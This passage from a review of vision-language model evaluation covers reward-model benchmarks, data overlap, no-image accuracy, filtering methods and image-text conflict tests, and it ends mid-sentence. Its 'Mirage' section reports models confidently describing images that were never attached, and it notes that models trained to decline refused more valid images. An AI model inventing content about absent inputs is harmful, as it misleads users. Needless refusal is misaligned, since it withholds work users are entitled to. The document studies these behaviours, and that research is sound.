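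Proxy-GRM's category scores are not comparable with the others. Its overall score is consistent with its category scores only if the hallucination category has 448 pairs and the general one 482, instead of 749 and 181. About 300 pairs seem to have moved from the hallucination category to the general one.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the models differ most on bias and least on short visual questions:

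| Category | DT2IT-MRM | Linear scorer (32B) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 79.5 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| Preference | 71.6 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 75.7 | 64.3 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Coding | 52.6 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Bias | 93.7 | 74.2 | 99.8 | 74.8 |
| Short visual questions | 89.1 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.2 scores almost perfectly on bias but matches the annotators' taste less often than the older GPT-4o. DT2IT-MRM leads on correctness and taste, but its accuracy on code is close to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of code in their training pairs.

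The bias category can also distort overall accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues trained 2B and 8B versions of their scorer on the same kind of data. The 2B version scored 99.8 percent on bias and the 8B version scored 18.7 percent, a difference the team attributes to a preference for shorter or longer answers. As a result, the 8B version has a lower overall accuracy, 65.9 percent against 70.8 percent, even though it scores higher in every other category.

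On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM reached 89.4 percent accuracy and a strict score of 71.7, compared with 68.2 and 41.3 for GPT-5.2. Small gaps on this benchmark mean little because they reflect only a few pairs. Another reward model, BaseReward, leads DT2IT-MRM by 2.4 points, a difference of four pairs.

### Errors in testing and overlap with training data

A faulty test procedure can inflate scores enormously. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the original evaluation of R1-Reward, a model that reasons before it decides, always put the preferred answer first. A model with a bias towards the first position would benefit from this. They tested the released model again:

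| Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 71.9% | 50.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 53.0% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6% | 47.6% |

The new scores may understate how well the model judges, because it often repeated itself and gave no verdict that the script could read. Qiu and colleagues still use the original figures as a baseline. Their own model scores 85.6 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, 3.4 points above an original figure that the retest did not reproduce.

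A model can also score higher on a benchmark because it was trained on some of the same data. Many of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs come from datasets that developers use for training. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of its pairs overlap with one of these datasets, RLAIF-V. Models they trained on RLAIF-V scored 80 percent on the overlapping pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60 to 64 percent. The models trained on RLAIF-V had no such advantage on the remaining pairs.

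Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed overlapping samples from DT2IT-MRM's training data, but similar data may raise scores even without exact copies. A model they trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF scored 94.7 percent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, whose pairs come from the same annotation project, but only 51.2 percent on VL-RewardBench. A model trained on 50,000 of their own pairs scored 77.1 percent on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 75.9 percent on VL-RewardBench.

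### Does a higher score mean better selection?

Li, Wei and colleagues checked whether VL-RewardBench predicts success in best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Two open models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and six judge models chose among the answers. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the improvement in the answering models' scores, at 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent.

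The correlations are good evidence that strong judges do better at both tasks, but they come from only six judges, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower one runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. The reasoning part of VL-RewardBench also uses questions from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests are more alike than VL-RewardBench and an unrelated task would be.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared three reward models in two downstream uses. DT2IT-MRM is the most accurate of the three on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, followed by Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward. One of the uses was best-of-four selection, in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. They tested this with three answering models on three benchmarks, and the reward models' usefulness followed the same order in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Skywork's choices were worse than both IXC's choices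 and the answering model's normal answers.

The team then used each reward model to build preference pairs for training another model. DT2IT-MRM was again the most useful. IXC now beat Skywork on all three benchmarks, but the differences were small, so this is weak evidence that their ranking reversed.

### Two scorers with equal accuracy

Li, Fan and colleagues studied what a reward-benchmark score leaves out. Their reward model runs the image, prompt and answer through an unmodified Qwen3-VL and averages its internal vectors for the answer's tokens into one vector $h$. The score is $w \cdot h$, and training changes only $w$, a vector of 2,048 numbers in the smallest version.

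The training pairs need no human preference labels. In each pair, the preferred answer is an existing caption and the rejected one is usually an altered copy. For instance, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other alterations shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption.

With a standard penalty on large weights, the best $w$ satisfies

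$$w = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w \cdot d)\; d\big], \qquad d = h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. In other words, $w$ is proportional to an average of the differences between preferred and rejected captions, and the pairs that the scorer still finds difficult count most. Training on other differences gives another $w$. A benchmark only checks whether $w \cdot d$ is positive for each of its own pairs, so two different vectors can have the same accuracy. The optimiser that the team used doesn't follow this formula exactly, which is why they also tested the idea by experiment.

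They sorted the altered captions with CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text matches an image. One scorer learned from the quarter of pairs in which the alteration lowered CLIP's rating most, the other from the quarter in which it lowered the rating least. Both used the 2B version of Qwen3-VL and 15,000 pairs. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test | Small drop in CLIP's rating | Large drop |
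|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The two scorers tie on Multimodal RewardBench but are 6.4 points apart on the hallucination pairs of another benchmark. That gap, 48 of 749 pairs, exceeds the margin of error of about 4.4 points. The reasoning gap is just as wide, but with only 317 pairs it could be due to chance.

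### Better captions from a scorer with lower accuracy

In a second experiment, the team trained the scorer on mistakes made by the models whose answers it would later choose among. Two Qwen3-VL models wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The team used CHAIR's object check to judge the captions and the known answers to judge the responses to questions. This produced 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, and about 70 percent of the pairs came from questions.

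The new scorer then picked one of 16 captions for each image. The share of captions with an invented object was 5.1 percentage points lower than when the models wrote their most probable caption (95 percent confidence interval, 3.1 to 7.1 points). On caption prompts left out of training, the reduction was 4.1 points. The earlier scorer, trained on altered captions, had not reduced the share.

Yet the new scorer did worse than the earlier one on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5 percent overall against 67.9 percent. It did worse even on the hallucination part, where its accuracy was 68.8 percent against 76.9 percent.

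According to the paper's abstract, the new scorer does worse than the old one on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results are mixed. Multimodal RewardBench 2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, mostly tests generated images. Only its reasoning task is relevant here, and only 350 of that task's roughly 1,000 pairs have text-only answers. On the whole task, the two scorers were about level (53.9 percent for the new one and 53.3 percent for the old one). With the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, a scorer trained first on altered captions and then on the model's own mistakes did slightly better on VL-RewardBench, at 69.0 against 68.0 percent.

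The caption experiment shows only that the chosen captions invent fewer COCO objects, because CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the outcome measure. Without a coverage score, it is unclear whether these captions mention less of the image.

### Why both findings can hold

Li, Wei and colleagues compared judges that differ greatly in general ability. A judge that can solve a college-level question is likely to recognise the right answer both in a benchmark pair and among eight candidates, so results on the two tasks correlate highly. Li, Fan and colleagues compared scorers built on the same or closely related models. These scorers have similar abilities, so their differences depend more on what each one learned to compare.

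Benchmark pairs often contrast answers from different models, or an answer with a deliberately damaged copy, whereas the candidates in best-of-N selection all come from one model and tend to be similar. When Li, Fan and colleagues added damaged copies to a set of such candidates, the scorers ranked the original above its copy at least 93 percent of the time. But the gap in score was usually smaller than the normal spread among the candidates, so detecting one altered word was not enough to find the most accurate of 16 captions.

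How much a scorer helps also depends on the candidate answers. On MathVista and MMMU, two benchmarks with known answers, taking the most common of 16 answers was 1.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than using the scorer. But on 500 hard questions where the 8B answering model was often confidently wrong, the most common answer was right only 66.8 percent of the time. The 2B scorer's choice was right 77.6 percent of the time and the 8B scorer's 74.0 percent, although the 8B scorer was more accurate on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer that a 2B model without reward training rated most probable gave 76.0 percent, so most of the gain over the majority vote required no reward training.

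## Removing or damaging the image

The most direct way to test whether a model's answer depends on the image is to withhold all or part of the image and ask the same question again. Hallucination rates and preference scores describe the answer but don't measure this dependence.

### No-image accuracy and image gain

No-image accuracy is a model's accuracy on a visual benchmark when the tester withholds the images. Image gain is what the images add:

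$$\text{image gain} = \text{accuracy with images} - \text{no-image accuracy}$$

*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports both accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks. The results, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Content | With images | Without images | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Questions selected because they need the image | 62.1 | 26.6 | 35.5 |
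| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 70.2 | 40.5 | 29.7 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 84.5 | 59.3 | 25.2 |

The model scored highest on AI2D, but the images contributed least there. On MMStar, its accuracy without images was close to the 25 percent expected by chance.

Image gain also depends on how well a model uses the image. For the results in the table, the image came before the question in the prompt. When the question came first, accuracy on MMStar was only 45.3 percent and the gain fell to 18.7 points, although the questions needed the image just as much.

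MMStar comes from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) by Chen, Li and colleagues, which stated the idea early and defined two measures. Let $S_v$ be a vision-language model's score with images, $S_{wv}$ its score without them, and $S_t$ the score of its underlying language model, which gets only the text:

$$\text{multi-modal gain} = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad \text{multi-modal leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

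The first measure, image gain, is a model's score with images minus its score without them. The second, leakage, is the model's score without images minus the score of its underlying language model, and is meant to detect benchmark questions that ended up in the training data. If a model scores 70 percent with images and 45 percent without, and its language model scores 35 percent, the gain is 25 points and the leakage is 10. Those 10 points suggest that the data used to train the model to process images included some of the questions or similar ones.

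A model can have a leakage of zero even if it has memorised questions. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, its underlying language model, on the same text-only questions, and LLaVA did consistently worse. A loss of ability like this can cancel out the gain from memorised questions. The measure also misses questions that leaked into the language model's own training data, because these raise $S_t$ as well.

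### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images without attaching the images. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

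The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. It rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models when the prompt told them to base all statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests. Models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than when researchers used programming interfaces. The 60 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday use.

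The judge's instructions seem reliable for this purpose. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave them to another judge model and compared its verdicts with human labels. Agreement was high for answers about blank images (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but the judge labelled too many answers about wrong images as mirages.

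Ahmed and colleagues also found that training can largely remove the behaviour. They trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, with a refusal as the target answer for all but the right one. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question, averaged over four training runs:

| Image shown | Before training | After training |
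|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

However, the model also refused unnecessarily more often, failing to answer for 14.8 percent of valid images, up from 2.6 percent.

### How much of a benchmark score remains

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images. Each model's average score was between 70 and 80 percent.

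For example, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images (47.9 percent) and scored 76.0 percent with them. The image gain is 28.1 points, and the ratio of no-image accuracy to accuracy with images is 0.63.

Part of the 47.9 percent is luck, however. Subtracting the chance level for four options, 25 percent, from both accuracies gives the share of the above-chance score that remains without images:

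$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} = \frac{22.9}{51.0} = 0.45$$

The correction is larger for yes/no questions. A model that scores 75 percent with images and 50 percent without them has a mirage score of 0.67, although random guessing would also score 50 percent.

The next table shows the same calculation for three of the models. MedXpertQA-MM is a benchmark of expert medical questions with five options, so its chance level is 20 percent.

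| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Image gain | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
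| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

*Mirage* reports that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The last row contradicts this, and so do Gemini 3 Pro's results on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, where it scored 32.1 percent without images and gained 36.7 points with them. After subtracting chance, GPT-5.1's gain from images on MMMU-Pro is also larger than its score without them. Still, a third to more than half of the above-chance score on these two benchmarks did not require the images.

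No-image accuracy also depends on what the prompt says about the missing image. In the main test, the prompt still referred to an image and required the model to choose an option. In a second test, the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess with a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in the second test on all three benchmarks compared. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5.

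Asadi and colleagues infer that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it treats the image as present. But the notice might instead have made the model more cautious, and they compared the two prompts on only one model. Under either explanation, a developer who looks for questions that can be answered from the text alone by asking models to guess will miss some.

### Knowledge, leaked questions and patterns in the wording

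A model can answer a visual question without the image if its training data covered the subject or included the question itself, or if the question's wording reveals the answer. No-image accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, to isolate the effect of wording and answer patterns. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 of its training questions without the images. On the private test questions, this model outperformed all the vision-language models in the comparison, and outperformed radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned regularities in the questions and options. The comparison was uneven because the model had been trained on questions of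 exactly this kind, but the result shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without seeing any X-rays.

There is weaker evidence that models have learned about specific benchmarks from public data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that the model was familiar with the benchmarks, though not necessarily with the individual questions.

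### B-Clean and the effect of luck

To compare models only on questions that need the image, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, and remove the questions that it can answer.
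4. Compare the models with images on what remains.

The filter removed 1,302 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions (75.3 percent) when run with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and without the optional step. It also removes a question if one model guesses correctly, so the share of questions that don't need the images may be lower than 75.3 percent.

A rough estimate of this effect, which is not in *Mirage*, treats the models as independent guessers. On a question that does need the image, each has a 75 percent chance of guessing wrong. The chance that at least one of the three guesses right is

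$$1 - 0.75^3 = 0.578$$

Luck alone would therefore remove about 58 percent of the questions that need the image. If a share $t$ of all questions is answerable from the text, the filter should remove $t + 0.578\,(1-t)$. Setting this equal to 0.753 gives a $t$ of about 0.41. The models may tend to guess the same option, and luck would then remove fewer questions. If their guesses were always identical, it would remove only 25 percent, and $t$ would be 0.67. Given the filter's result, about two fifths to two thirds of the questions could be answerable by at least one model without the image.

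The filter also distorts the scores on the remaining questions. When an image doesn't help, a model may give the answer it would have guessed without the image, and B-Clean keeps only questions for which that guess was wrong. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the filtered MicroVQA questions, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute values and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the filtering. They report that the ranking changed on two of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping second and third place both times. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, the gap between them is 1.1 points, or about 5 of 428 questions, which could easily be chance.

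*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that is less sensitive to lucky guesses. Five models answered each of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the image. The team removed a question if the average accuracy was above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7 percent of the questions.

If each of the five models guesses one of four options and repeats that guess all eight times, the average exceeds 50 percent only when at least three models guess correctly, which happens for about 10 percent of the questions. B-Clean's rule with five models would remove 76 percent of the questions. The drawback of the stricter requirement is that it keeps questions that only two of the five models can answer from the text.

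Yuan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models could answer with the image. This left 31.2 percent of the original pool, and the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 percent. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the original and filtered questions. Questions that don't need the image can therefore inflate scores considerably without changing the order of very different models.

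### Why POPE falls to chance without images

On some benchmarks, models' accuracy falls almost to chance without images. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on a sample from POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. The models' accuracy fell from 94–98 percent with the image to 50–57 percent without it.

The reason is how much the question reveals about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues express this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much an image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known:

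$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that can be expressed in bits. POPE has as many yes as no answers, so without the image, the answer to "Is there a chair in the image?" has an uncertainty of about one bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. A clear image removes nearly all of this uncertainty.

The text of a knowledge question often leaves less uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the question is "Which object on the counter is used to boil water for tea?" and the options are kettle, toaster, blender and sink. If the text alone makes "kettle" 90 percent likely and the other three options share the remaining 10 percent equally, the uncertainty is 0.63 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The image can then contribute at most 0.63 bits.

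The same quantity helps explain why models learn to ignore images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that removing the image raises the lowest achievable average training loss by exactly $I(A; V \mid Q)$. When a model can mostly predict the training answers from the questions alone, ignoring the image raises its loss very little.

A model with a language prior can still score near chance on POPE. In a version of the test that also allowed "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven models almost never answered yes when they were given no image, and four of them always answered no. Always answering no is a strong tendency, but it still gives 50 percent accuracy on POPE.

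On A-OKVQA, which combines images with general knowledge, the same models were still 38 to 51 percent accurate without images. Lan and colleagues describe this as near chance, but the dataset's usual multiple-choice format has four options, so chance is 25 percent.

### Results by question format and subject

The answer format strongly affects no-image accuracy. In June 2026, Singla and colleagues published results for questions that models answer in free text. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three build on the original question or on simpler questions about details. The fourth is based on the image alone and is meant to reveal as little as possible.

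Without images, six open models answered only 1 to 9 percent of the questions correctly. Scores were this low even on the original questions, some of which came from AI2D, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored 59.3 percent without images. Free-text answers prevent models from picking the right option by luck or using hints in the options. Refusals also count as wrong, so the low scores don't show whether the models guessed badly or declined to guess.

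| Model | Original question, with image | Without | Question written from the image, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Averaged over the four new questions, the image gain ranged from 16 points for Phi-4 Multimodal to 45 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models fail without the image, so the gains differ because Qwen3.5-9B is much better at answering with it, not because Phi-4 relies more on text. The team did not run the no-image test on closed models, so the study doesn't show whether those models can answer more of the questions from text.

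In the same study as their training experiment, Ahmed and colleagues compared ten sets of questions that differ in format and subject. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions with and without images. The table gives average accuracies, in percent, for eight of the sets:

| Questions about | Main format | Without images | With images | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
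| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | Open | 12 | 89 | 77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Open | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | Open | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | Yes/no and open | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | Yes/no and open | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | Multiple choice | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | Multiple choice | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | Multiple choice | 41 | 43 | 1 |

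Images mattered most when the answer was text in the image. They appeared to matter least for specialist multiple-choice questions, but the smallest gains are misleading. Most answers were limited to 128 tokens, which cut off longer reasoning, and models that cannot finish working through an image gain less from it. On MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged only 10 percent even with images, whereas GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 percent in *Mirage*. Their 43 percent on MedXpertQA-MM is also far below the 65.5 to 77.8 percent in the earlier table. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions without images, so its averages come from a small and unrepresentative selection.

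The same study shows that B-Clean's rule reveals little about multiple-choice questions. On 61.0 percent of them, at least one of the five models was right without the image, but with five random guessers the figure would be 69.9 percent. The models did worse than guessers partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. On open questions other than yes/no ones, where luck plays almost no role, at least one model was right without the image 17.5 percent of the time.

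Comparing a vision-language model with a separate text-only model is another way to estimate what the image adds. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 55.3 percent on questions about chest X-rays. Only three vision-language models did better, and the best of them, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8 percent. The 13.5-point difference is not strictly a measure of what the image adds, because the two models differ in more than access to the image.

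### Dropping visual tokens and covering parts of the image

Lan and colleagues also tested the effect of losing part of the image by randomly deleting up to 75 percent of the visual tokens before they reached the language model. For Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy fell by only about 3 percent. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and deleting a quarter of the tokens raised their accuracy slightly.

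The result partly reflects redundancy. If an image has 576 visual tokens, 144 remain after the deletion, spread across the picture. An object that covers a tenth of the image still has about 14 of them. Lan and colleagues caution that the remaining tokens may also carry some of the deleted content, because the encoder mixes information between image patches before it produces the tokens.

Covering part of the image itself avoids this problem, and it reduced accuracy much more than dropping tokens did. With 75 percent of the image area blacked out, the seven models' accuracy on POPE fell to between 76 and 81 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 94 to 76 percent, losing about two fifths of its margin over chance. The contrast suggests that token dropping greatly understates how much the models use the image, although Lan and colleagues consider the two results qualitatively similar.

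Free descriptions also became less complete. With 75 percent of the image blacked out, Qwen3-VL-8B's coverage on AMBER fell from 47.6 to 36.9 percent, and the share of invented objects rose from 6.8 to 9.8 percent. Without an image, 95.5 percent of its descriptions contained an invented object. InternVL3-8B had a hallucination rate of zero without images, but its coverage was also zero.

### Removing or replacing the object in question

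The team then edited only the object that a POPE question asked about. They used questions whose correct answer was yes and made three versions of each image. In the first, black pixels covered exactly the object. In the second, a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings. In the third, an image model replaced it with an unrelated object. These are the shares of yes answers:

| Model | Original image | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
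|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that models can give the expected answer without perceiving the object, and that POPE accuracy overstates how closely models check details. However, the surroundings are arguably legitimate evidence. A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is probably a baseball glove, and a person might well say so. The team attributes the lower rates with the black box to the fact that it also hides the outline and some of the context.

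Replacing the object is a fairer test because the image then contains evidence against the expected answer. The Qwen3-VL models respond to this evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 84 percent of the images with a black box but 34 percent of those with a replaced object. This is consistent with the model inferring a hidden object from context and usually dropping that inference when it can identify something else there. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate fell only from 71 to 63 percent.

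Even 34 percent is a high error rate if every edit worked. But some yes answers might be correct, for instance if a photograph shows several chairs and the edit replaces only one. Asking people the same questions about the edited images would show how many of the yes answers are wrong.

The probabilities that models assign to their answers reveal changes that the answers themselves can hide. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between yes and no:

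$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

On the original images the average margin was 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of yes. It fell to 2.20, or 9 to 1, when black pixels covered the object, and to 1.05, or about 3 to 1, when another object replaced it. Without an image it was −0.14, close to even odds. A model whose odds fall to 9 to 1 still answers yes, so its accuracy doesn't change even though it has lost much of its evidence.

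## Setting the image against the text and against prior knowledge

A model's accuracy without the image shows whether it needs the image to answer. In a conflict test, the model sees the image, but the text or the model's prior knowledge supports a different answer, so its answer shows which source it followed.

Suppose a photograph shows a drone with eight propellers. The prompt says that the drone has six, and most drones have four. A model that has to say how many propellers this drone has could give three answers:

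- "Eight" agrees with the image.
- "Six" agrees with the prompt and points to text bias, the tendency to follow text in the prompt that contradicts the image.
- "Four" agrees with neither and points to a language prior, a habit of giving the usual answer.

An ordinary hallucination benchmark would count "six" and "four" as the same error. The difference matters in practice because correcting the prompt removes the cause of "six" but not of "four". A model that can't make out the propellers could also guess either answer, so a good conflict test also checks what the model knows and what it can recognise.

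### Adding matching, corrupted and irrelevant text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, added text to 5,500 visual questions and tested ten models. One question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the correct answer is pepper. The added text came in three versions:

- Matching text says that the pizza has slices of green pepper.
- Corrupted text says that it has green broccoli florets.
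- Irrelevant text is a Wikipedia passage on another subject.

GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted texts. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. The measure of text bias uses only the questions for which the image-only and text-only answers differ:

$$\text{text preference ratio} = \frac{\text{answers that match the text-only answer}}{\text{answers that match the text-only or the image-only answer}}$$

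The table shows results for general questions about photographs, in percent. The ratios are for corrupted text.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
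| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell 51 points when a sentence contradicted the picture, while Claude Sonnet's did not fall. The effect also varied by task, with GPT-4o's ratio at 18 percent on scanned documents and 49 percent on mathematical problems with figures.

A large loss of accuracy may not show up in the ratio. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B have similar ratios, but GPT-4o lost 8 points of accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35. One possible reason is that the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. If a model keeps its image-only answer on 50 of 100 questions, switches to the text's answer on 20 and gives some other answer on 30, its ratio is 20/70, or 29 percent, although the text changed half of its answers.

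### What changes a model's text preference

Telling a model which source to use had little effect. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average ratio was 16.8 percent when the model was told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when it was told to focus on the image. Among the three LLaVA-NeXT models in the table, those with larger language models followed the corrupted text somewhat less often, but the largest still did so in about two thirds of the cases that the ratio counts.

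When Deng and colleagues put the text before the image instead of after it, Phi-3.5's text preference rose for all three kinds of text. They also found that unhelpful passages had more influence when they were more closely related to the question, which is a concern for systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt.

Models' confidence, measured as the probability they gave to their image-only and text-only answers, explains part of the pattern. Models mostly followed the text when they were confident about the text and unsure about the image, and mostly followed the image when the reverse was true. When they were unsure about both, they often gave a third answer.

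Training had a much larger effect than instructions. After LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained on 1,000 examples, some with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text, its accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent. But its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.3 to 87.6 percent, so it also made less use of correct information.

Deng and colleagues suggest that text bias comes from an imbalance in the training data. If a model learns from $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images, their upper limits on its expected error include these terms:

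$$\text{text only: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon \qquad \text{with images: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible gap between a model's errors on the two kinds of data. With nine text-only examples for every example with an image, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. A higher upper limit does not mean the actual error is higher, so the argument shows only that the imbalance could contribute to the bias.

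### VLind-Bench: three checks before the test

Measuring a language prior requires pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. Some of HallusionBench's edited images serve this purpose, but a wrong answer about such a picture can have several causes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, therefore put three checks before the actual test. In one of their examples, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword instead of a torch:

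| Stage | Picture | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the usual fact | Statue with torch | It holds a torch | It holds a sword |
| Recognition of the object | Statue with sword | The statue is there | An umbrella is there |
| Willingness to contradict common sense | Statue with sword, plus a sentence saying so | It holds a sword | It holds a torch |
| Language prior | Statue with sword | It holds a sword | It holds a torch |

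A model passes a stage only if it judges both statements correctly, which random guessing achieves 25 percent of the time. The final score is

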